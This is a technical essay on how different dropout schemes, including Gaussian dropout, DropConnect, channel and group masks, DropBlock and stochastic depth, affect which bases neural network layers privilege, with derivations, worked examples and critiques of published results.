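The equality between the two noises fails in the ReLU-output model, whose readout is not linear. Suppose the model has two units and two features of equal strength that it reconstructs perfectly without noise, with no bias. One feature is active with value 1 and the other is absent. With $s = 1$, the averaged squared errors are:

| Output and noise | Aligned | 45 degrees |
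|---|---|---|
| Linear output, either noise | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ReLU output, Bernoulli noise | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| ReLU output, Gaussian noise | 0.76 | 0.69 |

Bernoulli noise never makes the active feature's output negative, so the ReLU changes nothing in the aligned layer. Gaussian noise makes that output negative about 16% of the time, and the ReLU then limits the error. In the layer that mixes the features at 45 degrees, some of the noise lands on the absent feature's output, where the ReLU removes the negative half. The two layers would have equal errors without the ReLU, but with it the mixed layer's error is lower, by 0.25 for Bernoulli noise and 0.07 for Gaussian noise. When the noise is weaker, the aligned layer's error is nearly the same for both kinds. At $s = 0.25$, it is 0.25 for Bernoulli noise and 0.24 for Gaussian noise.

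These numbers are calculated with the weights fixed. Training would also adjust the sizes of the weights and the biases, which could change the balance. Experiments with small models have found alignment at high drop rates.

The difference between the noises should also shrink as more units contribute to each output, because a sum of many independent terms is nearly Gaussian whatever the mask's distribution. *A Deterministic Approximation to Neural SDEs* (2020) describes a layer of more than 20 units as wide enough for this in practice. But only active units contribute, so if a layer has just one, the output noise keeps the shape of that unit's mask distribution, however wide the layer is.

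*Variational Kernel Design for Internal Noise* (Liu, 2026) presents a theory that separates hard masks from smooth noise by how they change the ratios between positive activations. A binary mask can send such a ratio to zero or infinity, whereas multiplying by the exponential of a Gaussian variable changes the ratio's logarithm by a finite, Gaussian amount. Ordinary Gaussian dropout fits neither case, because its multiplier can be negative. The result therefore shows that the mean and variance of the noise don't determine all of its effects, but it doesn't establish which orientation Gaussian dropout favors.

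### The dispute over small-noise approximations

For other losses, the usual approach is to expand the loss to second order in the noise. The penalty is then approximately

$$\frac{s}{2}\sum_i h_i^2\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i^2},$$

which again depends only on the noise's covariance and so makes Bernoulli and Gaussian dropout equal. *Improved Dropout for Shallow and Deep Learning* (2016) sets the exact penalty for logistic loss, the standard loss for two-way classification, beside this approximation. The exact penalty averages exponentials of the noise, so every moment of the mask can matter.

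Schluter (2019), in *On approximating dropout noise injection*, argues that the approximation is ill-founded for logistic loss. The full expansion converges only if the noise moves the model's score by less than a certain limit, and dropout can move it arbitrarily far. Schluter puts the limit at $2\pi$. That looks wrong, because the function being expanded, $\log(1+e^z)$, has its nearest singularities at $\pm i\pi$. The limit at score $z$ is therefore $\sqrt{z^2+\pi^2}$, which is about 3.1 for an undecided prediction and more for a confident one. Schluter's objection still holds with the corrected limit, but divergence alone doesn't show that the approximation is bad, since the first terms of a divergent series can still be accurate. For squared error with a linear model, the third and higher derivatives are zero, so the expansion ends at the second-order term and always converges.

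Helmbold and Long (2017), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, give a more concrete reason for caution with a small ReLU network whose dropout penalty is negative, which is impossible under the linear formula. All the weights are 1, the input is $(1,-1)$ and the target is 8. Without noise, the output is 0 and the loss is 64. Dropping inputs and hidden units with probability one half lowers the average loss to 54, so the penalty is $-10$. The linear formula doesn't cover this case because the noise comes before a ReLU and shifts the average output toward the target.

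By contrast, Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, replaced dropout in language models with two terms derived from low-order expansions. One term approximated dropout's penalty, and the other approximated the randomness of its updates, using random signs scaled to dropout's variance instead of Bernoulli masks. The drop rate was 0.4, so the noise was not small. On the Penn Treebank text, an LSTM (a recurrent language model) trained with both terms reached a perplexity of 72.99, compared with 73.76 with dropout and 84.52 with the penalty term alone. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

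This is good evidence that covariance accounts for most of dropout's effect on prediction error in such models. It is weaker evidence about orientation, because Wei and colleagues did not measure whether features lined up with units, and networks with different orientations can predict equally well.

*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) fitted a ridge penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, to the effect of dropout on the gradient, and found that the penalty explained only a small part of that effect. This poor fit is not evidence against the unit-by-unit penalty derived above, because a ridge penalty is the same for all rotations of a layer.

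### Beyond small linear layers

Two results suggest that the pull toward mixing also occurs in nonlinear networks. In *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, Mori and Mignacco (2025) work out mathematically how a two-layer network with a smooth S-shaped activation function learns to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. Without dropout, each unit eventually specializes in one of the teacher's features. When the two networks have the same number of units and the learning rate is small, a high enough drop rate prevents this, and every unit keeps overlapping equally with all the features. Strong dropout here works against alignment with the axes, which the activation function already makes special.

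*Understanding Transformer Encoder-Decoder Representations through Bernoulli Dropout* (2026) studies when masking leaves a model's top-ranked choice unchanged. This depends on $\|h\|_2^4/\|h\|_4^4$, which is 1 for a vector on an axis and $k$ for one spread equally over $k$ units. The larger this quantity is, the more robust the choice is to masking. If the $n$ coordinates of $h$ average zero, the quantity equals $n$ divided by their kurtosis, so vectors with lower kurtosis withstand masking better.

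In very wide networks, however, the penalty may hardly matter. Pal and colleagues show that at a fixed drop rate, adding units to a linear network can make the penalty arbitrarily small. *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (Chizat, Marion and Yesbay, 2025) finds that in wide two-layer networks the penalty persists only if the learning rate shrinks at least as fast as one over the width and training keeps only a few units at each step. At ordinary settings, dropout becomes equivalent to computing the gradient without noise and then randomly masking each unit's update.

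Maass and Chizat (2026), in *Dropout and Random Gradient Masking Are Asymptotically Equivalent in Large ResNets*, extend this to deep residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to a running total. Their limit may still depend on the mask's distribution beyond its variance, and the proof requires bounded masks, which excludes Gaussian noise. Bernoulli and Gaussian dropout could therefore differ even where the penalty has vanished. Masked updates still act unit by unit, but their average is the ordinary gradient, which has no preferred orientation in a linear layer. Any effect on the features' orientation would have to come from the variation of the updates around that average, and neither paper derives the direction of such an effect.

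Real networks seem to lie in between. When Wei and colleagues trained a Transformer on the large WikiText-103 collection, their penalty term alone lowered perplexity from 29.45 to 24.12, while dropout lowered it to 23.39. So the penalty can still provide much of dropout's benefit in a network of practical size.

### What to look for in a trained layer

Kurtosis alone is a poor test of these predictions, because in a wide linear layer it should be near 3 under every kind of noise considered here. A more sensitive test is to compute each unit's share of the penalty, $\|u_i\|^2\,\mathbb{E}[h_i^2]$, and compare the spread of these shares with their spread after random rotations of the layer.

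If training used unit dropout or Gaussian dropout and the linear theory applies, the shares should be closer to equal in the original layer than in the rotated copies. At equal $s$, the two kinds of noise should give the same result. They could differ with a nonlinear readout or a different loss, especially when the noise is strong and few units are active. With either isotropic control, the original layer should look like another rotated copy. Pal and colleagues show that DropConnect is equivalent to unit dropout in linear networks with one hidden layer. The penalty is the same when the masks act on the readout weights, so the test applies there too. Channel dropout drops values in groups and has a different penalty, so the test does not apply to it unchanged.

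High kurtosis in a linear layer trained with ordinary dropout would be evidence against the averaged-loss account, because under that account features have no tendency to align with single units.

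## DropConnect: masking weights instead of units

The noise from unit dropout depends only on the activation vector $h$. DropConnect masks each connection separately, so its noise also depends on how the weights and inputs combine to produce $h$. Two layers with identical activations can therefore receive different noise, and the noise depends on the input layer's basis as well as the output layer's.

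### Noise from weight masks

In the layer $h = Wx$, unit $i$ is a sum of terms $W_{ij}x_j$, one for each input. DropConnect multiplies each term by its own number $M_{ij}/q$, which has mean 1 and variance $s$. The variances of independent terms add, so the noise in unit $i$ has mean zero and variance

$$s\sum_j W_{ij}^2 x_j^2.$$

Wan and colleagues give the same variance, apart from their scaling convention, and use it at test time to approximate each unit's masked sum with a Gaussian. Each unit has its own mask, so the noise is independent across units.

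Rotating the outputs changes this noise. Suppose there are two inputs and two units, with $W$ the identity matrix and $x = (1, 0)$. Then $h = (1,0)$, and the noise has covariance $\mathrm{diag}(s, 0)$. After a 45-degree rotation of the outputs, $h$ is $(0.71, 0.71)$ and the covariance is $\mathrm{diag}(s/2, s/2)$, with independent noise in the two units. Rotating the original noise would instead have made it perfectly correlated across the two units. When only one input is active, as here, each unit has a single term and DropConnect is the same as unit dropout on the outputs. The commutation test has to hold for every input, so DropConnect allows no more output rotations than unit dropout does, which leaves only signed permutations.

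Rotating the inputs also changes the noise. Suppose one unit has weights $(1,1)$ and receives the input $(1,1)$. Its value is 2 and its noise has variance $2s$. If we rotate the inputs by 45 degrees and adjust the weights to match, both vectors become $(1.41, 0)$. The unit's value is still 2, but the variance is now $4s$.

An input rotation $R$ that leaves the noise distribution unchanged must also be a signed permutation. Suppose a unit reads only input $k$ while only input $l \neq k$ is active, so it receives no signal and no noise. After the rotation, its noise has variance $s\sum_j R_{jk}^2R_{jl}^2$, which is zero only if columns $k$ and $l$ of $R$ never have nonzero entries in the same row. This must hold for every pair of columns, so $R$ is a signed permutation. DropConnect therefore singles out the axes of both the layer below the weights and the layer above.

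Wan and colleagues also mask the biases, treating each one as a weight on an extra input fixed at 1. This adds $s b_i^2$ to the variance of unit $i$. *Universal Approximation in Dropout Neural Networks* (2020) uses the name DropConnect only for the version that does not mask biases. The formulas below also leave biases unmasked.

### The penalty and its two special cases

Now send $h$ through a linear readout $U$ and measure squared error. With $u_i$ again the outgoing weights of unit $i$, the penalty is

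$$s\sum_i \|u_i\|^2\sum_j W_{ij}^2\,\mathbb{E}[x_j^2].$$

Unit dropout on $h$ has $\mathbb{E}[h_i^2]$ in place of the inner sum, and

$$\mathbb{E}[h_i^2] = \sum_j W_{ij}^2\,\mathbb{E}[x_j^2] + \sum_{j\neq k} W_{ij}W_{ik}\,\mathbb{E}[x_jx_k].$$

So DropConnect's penalty leaves out the cross-products. Unit dropout would produce the same penalty if the inputs kept their mean squares but the product of every pair averaged zero.

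The two penalties are equal if the average products are zero. Uncorrelated inputs can still have a nonzero average product. For example, two independent ReLU outputs are never negative, so their average product is positive unless one of them is always zero.

This equality doesn't require the inputs to have equal mean squares, but their mean squares do affect whether the input axes matter. If the average products of different inputs are zero and the mean squares are equal, rotating the inputs preserves both properties and leaves the penalty unchanged, so only the output axes matter. If the mean squares differ, rotating the inputs generally creates nonzero average products and changes the penalty.

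The other special case is a layer with nothing after it, so that $h$ itself is the output. Every $\|u_i\|$ is then 1, and the penalty becomes

$$s\sum_j \mathbb{E}[x_j^2]\sum_i W_{ij}^2.$$

This is the penalty for unit dropout on the inputs, because each input contributes its mean square times the squared length of its outgoing weights. Rotating the outputs leaves those lengths unchanged, so the averaged loss doesn't depend on the output axes, although the noise does. LeJeune, Javadi and Baraniuk (2021), in *The Flip Side of the Reweighted Coin*, note that masking weights is equivalent to masking inputs in linear regression. With a single output, even the individual noisy predictions have the same distribution under both kinds of masking.

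| Weights that DropConnect masks | Penalty equals unit dropout on | Axes that affect the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Into a hidden layer, general inputs | Neither layer | Inputs and hidden units |
| Into a hidden layer, inputs with zero average products and equal mean squares | The hidden units | Hidden units |
| Into the final output | The inputs to those weights | Inputs to those weights |

Like unit dropout, DropConnect favors equal units. If we absorb each input's root-mean-square size into its weights, replacing $W_{ij}$ by $W_{ij}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[x_j^2]}$, the DropConnect penalty takes the form that Mianjy and colleagues analyzed. The noiseless loss still depends only on the product $UW$, so at a global optimum every hidden unit contributes equally to the penalty, even if the inputs are correlated.

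### A published equivalence that needs a condition

Pal and colleagues report an equivalence between DropConnect and unit dropout. The theorem behind it places no condition on the inputs, but it cannot hold for all inputs, even with a single hidden unit.

Let the unit have weights $(1,-1)$ and an outgoing weight of 1, and let the input be $(1,1)$, the target 0 and the keep probability $0.5$. The hidden value is 0, so unit dropout adds no noise. Half the time, DropConnect keeps both weights or drops both, which gives 0. Otherwise it keeps just one, which gives 2 or $-2$ after dividing by the keep probability. The variance is 2, so the average loss is 2, whereas the theorem gives 0.

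The input $(1,-1)$ gives a hidden value of 2. Unit dropout then adds noise of variance 4, while DropConnect again adds noise of variance 2. If the training data contain both inputs equally often, the cross-products of their coordinates cancel and both penalties average 2. The equality therefore holds for averages over a dataset, but the noise on individual examples can still be very different.

The proof first splits the variance into one contribution per hidden unit, which is correct because each unit has its own masks. It then replaces each contribution with a multiple of the unit's squared activations, summed over the training set, on the grounds that the masks within a unit are independent. But independence only gives a sum of separate contributions from the inputs, $\sum_j W_{ij}^2x_j^2$. Replacing that with $(\sum_j W_{ij}x_j)^2$ requires the cross-products to sum to zero over the training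 set.

The paper's synthetic experiment could not have exposed the gap. Pal and colleagues trained a linear network on 1,000 inputs from a 100-dimensional standard normal distribution, so the average product of any two different coordinates was close to zero. At the random starting weights, the leftover cross-products would typically change the total penalty by less than 1%, so the curves for dropout and DropConnect should nearly coincide, as they did. The condition matters more for the deep networks that the theorem also covers, because the inputs to their masked weights are learned features, whose average products need not be zero.

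Senen-Cerda and Sanders (2020) state a sufficient condition in *Asymptotic convergence rate of Dropout on shallow linear neural networks*. They first whiten the data, transforming the inputs so that the average product of any two different inputs is zero and all inputs have the same mean square, and then derive penalties of the same form for dropout and DropConnect. Their DropConnect masks the weights on both sides of the hidden layer, so a path through a unit survives only if both of its weights do. This raises the penalty's strength from $(1-q)/q$ to $(1-q^2)/q^2$, or from 1 to 3 when $q = 0.5$.

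Senen-Cerda and Sanders also estimate how quickly gradient descent with very small steps approaches the optimal weights when it starts near them. In a network with one output and many hidden units, the rate is roughly inversely proportional to the number of hidden units. Training a wide layer may therefore end before the shares become equal.

### Why the pull toward redundancy can be weaker

Suppose $n$ inputs each contribute the same amount $a$ to a unit. Its value is $na$, and the standard deviation of its DropConnect noise is $a\sqrt{sn}$, so the noise relative to the signal is

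$$\sqrt{s/n}.$$

With 100 inputs and $s = 1$, that is 10%. Under unit dropout it is 100%, however many inputs the unit has.

This comparison depends on the terms having the same sign. If their signs are random, the unit's value is typically only about $a\sqrt n$, and the relative noise is about $\sqrt s$, as under unit dropout. That is why the two penalties can be equal when the average products vanish. Between these extremes, suppose the terms have equal mean squares and the average product of any two is a fraction $\rho$ of that mean square. The DropConnect penalty for the unit is then

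$$\frac{1}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

times the unit-dropout penalty. For 100 terms and $\rho = 0.1$, this is about 9%. Independent standard Gaussians that have passed through ReLUs have $\rho = 1/\pi$, so a unit that adds up 100 of them with equal weights has about 3% of the unit-dropout penalty.

The two-unit example with features of squared strength 3 and 1 shows how this affects orientation. Its unit-dropout penalty was $10s$ with the features along the units and $8s$ at 45 degrees. If each input is replaced by 100 identical copies, each with a hundredth of the original weight, and the outgoing weights stay the same, the activations don't change. Unit dropout therefore still gives $10s$ and $8s$, while DropConnect on the incoming weights gives $0.1s$ and $0.08s$. The 45-degree orientation still has the lower penalty, but only by $0.02s$ instead of $2s$. Each unit already receives 100 copies of each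 input, so it gains little from another unit duplicating its signal.

Bernoulli and Gaussian masks can have different effects when a ReLU follows the noise. With DropConnect, each unit's noise is already a sum of many terms, so the difference should be smaller than with unit dropout unless a few large terms dominate the sum.

### Deleting a weight is not a small change

In the analysis by Shalova and colleagues, where weak noise makes the weights drift along the set of zero-loss solutions, the drift lowers a function that depends on the kind of mask. For Gaussian DropConnect, the function is

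$$\frac12\sum_j w_j^2\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_j^2},$$

where $j$ now runs over all the masked weights. For Bernoulli DropConnect, it is

$$w\cdot\nabla L(w) + \sum_j\big(L(w\text{ with }w_j=0)-L(w)\big).$$

On the zero-loss set, the loss and its gradient are both zero, so the Bernoulli function reduces to the sum, over all weights, of the loss after deleting only that weight.

At a drop rate of 1%, $s$ is about 0.01. Gaussian noise of that variance typically changes every weight by around 10% at every step. Bernoulli noise removes a given weight 1% of the time and otherwise leaves it almost unchanged. The curvature of the loss at the current weights predicts the effect of a 10% change well, but it can be a poor predictor of the effect of a deletion.

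For a linear network with squared error, the loss is a quadratic function of any single weight, so its second derivative gives the exact increase in loss from deleting that weight from a zero-loss solution. Both functions then equal the DropConnect penalty divided by $s$, and both kinds of noise favor the same orientations.

A ReLU breaks this agreement. Suppose a unit has weights $(2,-1)$, input $(1,1)$ and target 1, which it fits exactly. Deleting the first weight leaves $-1$, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the squared error is 1. Deleting the second leaves 2, and the squared error is again 1. The Bernoulli function is therefore 2, while the Gaussian function is $4 + 1 = 5$. Without the ReLU, both would be 5. The theorem requires a smooth loss, but a slightly rounded ReLU gives nearly the same numbers. The two kinds of DropConnect could therefore move a nonlinear network toward different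 solutions even at very low drop rates. Shalova and colleagues do not examine how this would affect the orientation of features.

The drift is also slow, taking on the order of $1/(\alpha s)$ steps, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. With $\alpha$ and $s$ both at 0.01, that is 10,000 steps, times a factor that depends on the network. A short run could reach zero loss without visible drift. The randomness from training on small batches causes no drift on this time scale in their analysis, so it shouldn't hide the effect of the masks.

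### One mask per batch or one per example

Wan and colleagues report that DropConnect needs a separate mask for each example, because a single mask for a batch of 128 does not regularize enough in practice. *PerNodeDrop* (Omathil, 2025) reports that most modern software libraries nevertheless share the mask across the batch for efficiency.

Sharing the mask does not change the averaged loss, because each example still sees a mask from the same distribution, so the penalty and its axes stay the same. But it can make individual updates noisier. With separate masks, much of the mask noise cancels when training averages the gradient over a batch, whereas with a shared mask the errors can add up. The weaker regularization that Wan and colleagues saw must have a cause other than the averaged loss, perhaps these noisier updates.

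PerNodeDrop draws a separate mask for every example. When it masks each connection independently with zeros and ones, it is close to the original DropConnect. Omathil's implementation also allows a mask with one value per input, which all the units share. This is ordinary unit dropout on the inputs, and its noise doesn't single out any axes in the output layer. Anyone inspecting a network trained with PerNodeDrop therefore needs to know the mask's shape as well as the drop rate.

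In Omathil's experiment on CIFAR-10, PerNodeDrop with binary masks reached a validation loss of 0.820 at a drop rate of 0.6. Unit dropout reached 0.836 at 0.5, and DropConnect, which Omathil defines with a shared mask, reached 0.913 at 0.1. Noisier updates would explain why DropConnect's best drop rate was so low, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

### What an analyst should find

The quantity to compute for each connection is its share of the penalty,

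$$\|u_i\|^2\,W_{ij}^2\,\mathbb{E}[x_j^2].$$

Summing the shares over the inputs gives a total for each output unit, and summing them over the outputs gives a total for each input unit. If the linear theory applies and training gets close to a global optimum, the output units' totals should be closer to equal in the trained layer than after random rotations of the outputs. The same should hold for the input units under rotations of the inputs, provided the inputs come from an earlier linear layer that training could reorient. Raw data have fixed axes, so when the inputs are raw data, the prediction covers only the outputs. For DropConnect on the final readout, it covers only the hidden units that feed the readout.

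Kurtosis should again be near 3 in wide linear layers. When many inputs agree, the differences between orientations are also small relative to the rest of the loss, so even the unit totals may show little effect.

The published comparisons don't settle whether any of this happens. Wan and colleagues compared error rates on handwritten digits, using networks with two layers of 800 units. DropConnect had a lower error than unit dropout with ReLU units (1.20% against 1.28%) but a higher one with sigmoid units (1.55% against 1.38%). Omathil compared losses and accuracies. Neither reports a test of whether features line up with units. In *DropConnect Is Effective in Modeling Uncertainty of Bayesian Deep Networks*, Mobiny, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) keep applying the masks after training and use the spread of repeated predictions to estimate the network's uncertainty. The axis-dependent noise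 remains in a network used this way, so it can be measured directly.

A good first test would use a linear hidden layer with many correlated inputs. Unit dropout should equalize $\|u_i\|^2\,\mathbb{E}[h_i^2]$ across the hidden units, while DropConnect should equalize the totals that leave out the cross-products. These quantities differ when the inputs are correlated, so one could tell from the trained weights which kind of noise was used in training.

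## Channel dropout and other masks shared across values

Channel dropout uses one mask for all the values in a feature map, whereas DropConnect gives every weight its own. Sharing a mask changes which axes the noise privileges and how strongly it acts on them.

### Channels and positions

Write a convolutional activation as a table $H$ with one row per channel and one column per position in the image. Channel dropout multiplies each row by its own mask value, so $\tilde H = DH$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $m_c/q$. Mixing the positions means multiplying by a matrix $B$ on the right, and

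$$(DH)B = D(HB).$$

The order makes no difference, whatever $B$ and the mask are. Channel dropout therefore singles out no position.

Mixing the channels multiplies $H$ on the left by $Q$, and $QDH$ generally differs from $DQH$. Within a single column, channel dropout is unit dropout, so signed permutations are the only channel rotations that preserve it. Ordinary dropout, with a separate mask for every value, is unit dropout on the whole table, so it singles out both channels and positions.

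Even without dropout, convolution makes positions special because each filter covers a small neighborhood, but it doesn't make channels special. Without a ReLU in between, we can rotate the channels the same way at every position and undo the rotation in the next layer's filters. The noise can then privilege the channels, or other directions if the mask acts in rotated channel axes, as Rahmani and Atia did.

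### Why sharing makes the noise stronger

Suppose a channel has the constant value $a$ over a 7 by 7 map, and the next layer averages the map. Under channel dropout, the noise in the average has variance $sa^2$. With a separate mask for each value, most of the noise cancels and the variance is $sa^2/49$. At $s = 1$, the standard deviation of the noise is as large as the signal under channel dropout, but only 14% of it with separate masks.

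The ratio of the two variances depends on how activation is spread across the feature map. If $k$ positions share the same nonzero value and the rest are zero, separate masks leave $1/k$ of the variance that a channel mask leaves. When $k = 1$, both give the same noise.

Averaging is one way of mixing positions, so channel dropout before the average is the same as unit dropout after it. The linear theory therefore still applies, with channel averages in place of units. If the two features of squared strength 3 and 1 are constant across the map, separate masks reduce the earlier penalties of $10s$ and $8s$ to about $0.20s$ and $0.16s$. Both schemes favor mixing the features across channels, but this preference is 49 times weaker with separate masks.

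Tompson and colleagues turned to channel dropout because neighboring positions are correlated, and this correlation also affects the gradient. A filter's weights receive gradient from every position. When one position is dropped, its neighbor still supplies nearly the same gradient, so dropping individual positions mainly acts like a lower learning rate. They placed channel dropout before one layer of their network and reported a significant gain in locating wrists on FLIC, a set of about 5,000 film stills. The gain came at large distance thresholds, because the network made fewer gross errors.

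*Reconciling Feature-Reuse and Overfitting in DenseNet with Specialized Dropout* (2018) compared masks on single values, channels and whole layers. It found that channel masks worked best in DenseNet, an image classifier in which each layer takes the outputs of all earlier layers as input.

A common argument for channel dropout, repeated in *Don't ignore Dropout in Fully Convolutional Networks* (2019), is that each channel records one feature, so dropping the channel removes that feature from the whole image. This assumes that features already align with individual channels. If a feature is spread equally over $k$ channels, dropping one removes only $1/k$ of its strength. The paper also notes that a channel may detect different features in different parts of the image, in which case dropping it removes several at once.

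### Masks on groups of units

Now divide a layer's units into fixed groups, and let all the units in group $g$ share the mask value $m_g$. Write $h_g$ for the part of the activation vector in that group. For any invertible matrix $A$ acting inside the group,

$$A\left(\frac{m_g}{q}\,h_g\right) = \frac{m_g}{q}\,(A h_g).$$

The mask scales every value in a group by the same factor, so no axis within the group is special. Rotations that mix groups generally fail the test. If the groups are equal in size, the earlier argument about columns applies to whole groups, and the only rotations that pass are those that reorder the groups and rotate within them. For 512 units in 64 groups of eight, these rotations have 1,792 degrees of freedom, while the rotations that pass under unit dropout have none.

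Pal and colleagues derived the penalty for such masks under squared error with a linear readout. If $U_g$ contains the outgoing weights of group $g$, it is

$$s\sum_g \mathbb{E}\,\|U_g h_g\|^2.$$

With one unit per group, this is the penalty for unit dropout. With larger groups, the penalty depends only on each group's total contribution to the output, so replacing $h_g$ by $Ah_g$ and $U_g$ by $U_gA^{-1}$ changes neither the output nor the penalty.

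Redundancy now helps only between groups, because the units in a group are dropped together. Suppose a tied linear layer has four units in two pairs and stores two features with squared strengths 3 and 1. The penalty is $10s$ whether each pair holds one feature or one pair holds both and the other is empty. It is lowest, at $5s$, when each pair holds both features at half their squared strength. The features can then lie at any angle inside each pair, provided they stay perpendicular to each other.

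More generally, if each group has room for all the features, the penalty for a given input-output function is lowest when the groups contribute identically. So group masks privilege the division into groups, but they favor groups that duplicate each other over groups that specialize in different features. When there are more features than units in a group, the groups cannot all be complete copies. Pal and colleagues show that the groups' contributions still have equal size at a global optimum, if training also optimizes the layer's width and $s$ grows in proportion to the number of groups.

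Group masks also shrink weak features less than unit dropout does. In the four-unit example with $s = 1$, unit dropout lowers the squared strengths from 3 and 1 to about 2.33 and 0.33. Masks on two pairs lower them to 2 and about 0.67, which preserves their ratio. Pal and colleagues found the corresponding pattern in a ResNet-50 with masks on blocks of five units in its 80-unit final hidden layer. The singular values of its predictions, which measure the strengths of their independent components, closely matched the theory except for the smallest one. This match confirms the penalty's effect on the function but is little evidence about whether any group is meaningful.

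Attention heads are natural groups for a shared mask. A transformer's attention layer has several heads, each of which weighs the input words in its own way and outputs a block of numbers. *Scheduled DropHead* (Zhou, Ge and colleagues, 2020) gave each head one mask value. The linear layer after the heads can undo any mixing within a head's output, so these masks don't privilege a basis there, whereas ordinary dropout on the same numbers would.

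They trained English-to-German translation models with and without DropHead, then removed the most important head from each. Removing it from the attention from decoder to encoder lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, by 1.05 points without DropHead and 0.79 with it. In the encoder's own attention, the score fell by 0.47 points without DropHead and 0.31 with it. The smaller declines with DropHead fit the predicted pull toward equal contributions, but they don't show that individual heads became easier to interpret.

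### DropBlock masks regions of an image

Pal and colleagues call their group masks DropBlock, but they divide the units into fixed blocks. The original method, from *DropBlock* (Ghiasi, Lin and Le, 2018), picks random centers in each feature map and erases a square around each one, so its blocks can fall anywhere and overlap. Pal and colleagues found that the two versions gave nearly the same training curves once they matched the drop rates, but similar curves do not imply that the two versions have the same symmetries.

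Mixing two positions in the same fixed block leaves the noise unchanged. If the blocks can move and are smaller than the map, a block can cover one of any two positions but not the other, so mixing them changes the noise, though only slightly for neighbors. With 7 by 7 squares, 49 block centers would erase a given position away from the map's edge, and 42 of them would also erase its horizontal neighbor. The masks at the two positions therefore have a correlation of about 0.86 at low drop rates.

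DropBlock privileges channels, as channel dropout does, if each channel has its own dropped regions. If all channels share the same regions, the mask multiplies the columns of $H$ and commutes with every mixing of the channels, so it privileges positions in the image and no channel. Ghiasi and colleagues tried both and found that separate masks tended to work better, so their standard version privileges channels.

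On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, a ResNet-50 averaged 76.51% accuracy without noise, 76.80% with ordinary dropout, 77.41% with channel dropout and 78.13% with DropBlock. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mask shape, because ordinary dropout and channel dropout were applied only to the convolution branches, while DropBlock's best setup also covered the skip connections and raised the drop rate gradually.

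A second experiment isolates the effect of the mask's shape better. It compares a network trained with 7 by 7 blocks to one trained with masks on single values. Both withstood single-value masks at test time, but the second lost accuracy faster under 7 by 7 blocks. Training with single-value masks evidently didn't make the network robust to losing a whole patch.

### One mask for the whole layer

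If all the units in a layer share one mask value, the noisy vector is $(m/q)\,h$. Scaling by $m/q$ commutes with every linear map, including rotations, so the mask privileges no basis. The penalty is $s\,\mathbb{E}\|Uh\|^2$, which is the same in every orientation. For the two-unit example, it is $10s$ at every angle. Mixing the features doesn't lower it, because both units are dropped together.

Hard zeros don't by themselves privilege a basis. For example, a whole-layer mask has the same total variance and all-or-nothing form as unit dropout, but all of its noise lies along $h$.

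Stochastic depth is a practical example. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, flipped one coin $b_\ell$ for each residual block $f_\ell$ in a very deep image classifier:

$$h_\ell = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(b_\ell\, f_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + h_{\ell-1}\big).$$

When the coin comes up 0, the block contributes nothing and its input passes through unchanged. The coin scales every direction of the block's output equally, so it privileges no basis. This network's axes are still special, because the ReLU after the sum acts on each coordinate separately. In an architecture that adds block outputs without a ReLU, stochastic depth would not privilege any basis for the running total. It would still distinguish between blocks, because each block has its own coin.

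Stochastic depth lowered the error of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 from 6.41% to 5.25%. Huang and colleagues report that ordinary dropout gave practically no improvement on networks of this kind. So at least on CIFAR-10, noise that singles out no unit regularized better than ordinary dropout. On ImageNet, the error was slightly higher with stochastic depth than without noise, at 21.98% against 21.78%.

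### What to inspect, and what trained networks show

The table lists the directions worth inspecting if the mask is the only thing that makes any direction special.

| Values that share a mask | Mixing that leaves the noise unchanged | What to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Channels and positions |
| All positions in a channel | Positions | Channels |
| All channels in an image region | Channels | Regions, but no particular channel |
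| A group of units | Units inside the group | Whole groups |
| The whole layer | Everything | No particular direction |

In a linear layer with group masks, what a single unit responds to depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates within its group. The useful quantity is the group's total contribution, $\mathbb{E}\|U_gh_g\|^2$. Rotations within groups should leave these totals unchanged, and the totals should be closer to equal before a rotation that mixes groups than after it. For channel dropout followed by averaging, the same test applies to the channel averages.

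None of this makes meaningful channels or groups likely. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) names two causes of polysemantic channels, superposition and the lack of a privileged basis. Channel dropout provides a privileged basis but doesn't remove superposition, and its penalty can itself favor mixing.

The most direct test supports this. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, trained AlexNet to recognize 365 kinds of scene, with and without 50% channel dropout on its last convolutional layer. With dropout, far fewer channels in that layer matched a labeled visual concept, and overall accuracy was 2% lower. Removing a single channel from the network trained with dropout also did much less damage to the class that depended on it most.

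The smaller damage is weak evidence on its own, because the network had trained with missing channels. The drop in concept matches is harder to explain that way. But the layer used ReLU, and the dropout-trained network's channels were not rotated, so the test shows that channel dropout reduced alignment but not how much remained.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) gives partly contrary evidence. It scores a neuron's clarity by the similarity among the images that activate it most. Dropping 40% of neurons during training raised average clarity from 41.8% to 47.1% in a VGG-13 image classifier, but also raised redundancy between neurons from 81.6% to 85.1%. Two ResNets barely changed. The paper describes the noise as setting neurons to zero, which could mean masking single values or whole channels.

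The rise in redundancy agrees with the linear theory. The rise in clarity doesn't contradict the AlexNet result outright, because a neuron can respond to a consistent set of images without matching a labeled concept. *Reflash Dropout in Image Super-Resolution* (2021) also found that dropout made channels more equal in networks that sharpen images. Networks trained with dropout maintained their performance with only a third of their channels.

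Groups can become meaningful if the mask depends on the input. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divided layers of 512 units into 4, 8 or 16 groups and kept only the most active group for each image. An extra loss term encouraged a clear winner for each image and balanced use of the groups overall. Related classes, such as different kinds of dog, went to the same group about three times as often as expected by chance, and accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of ordinary training.

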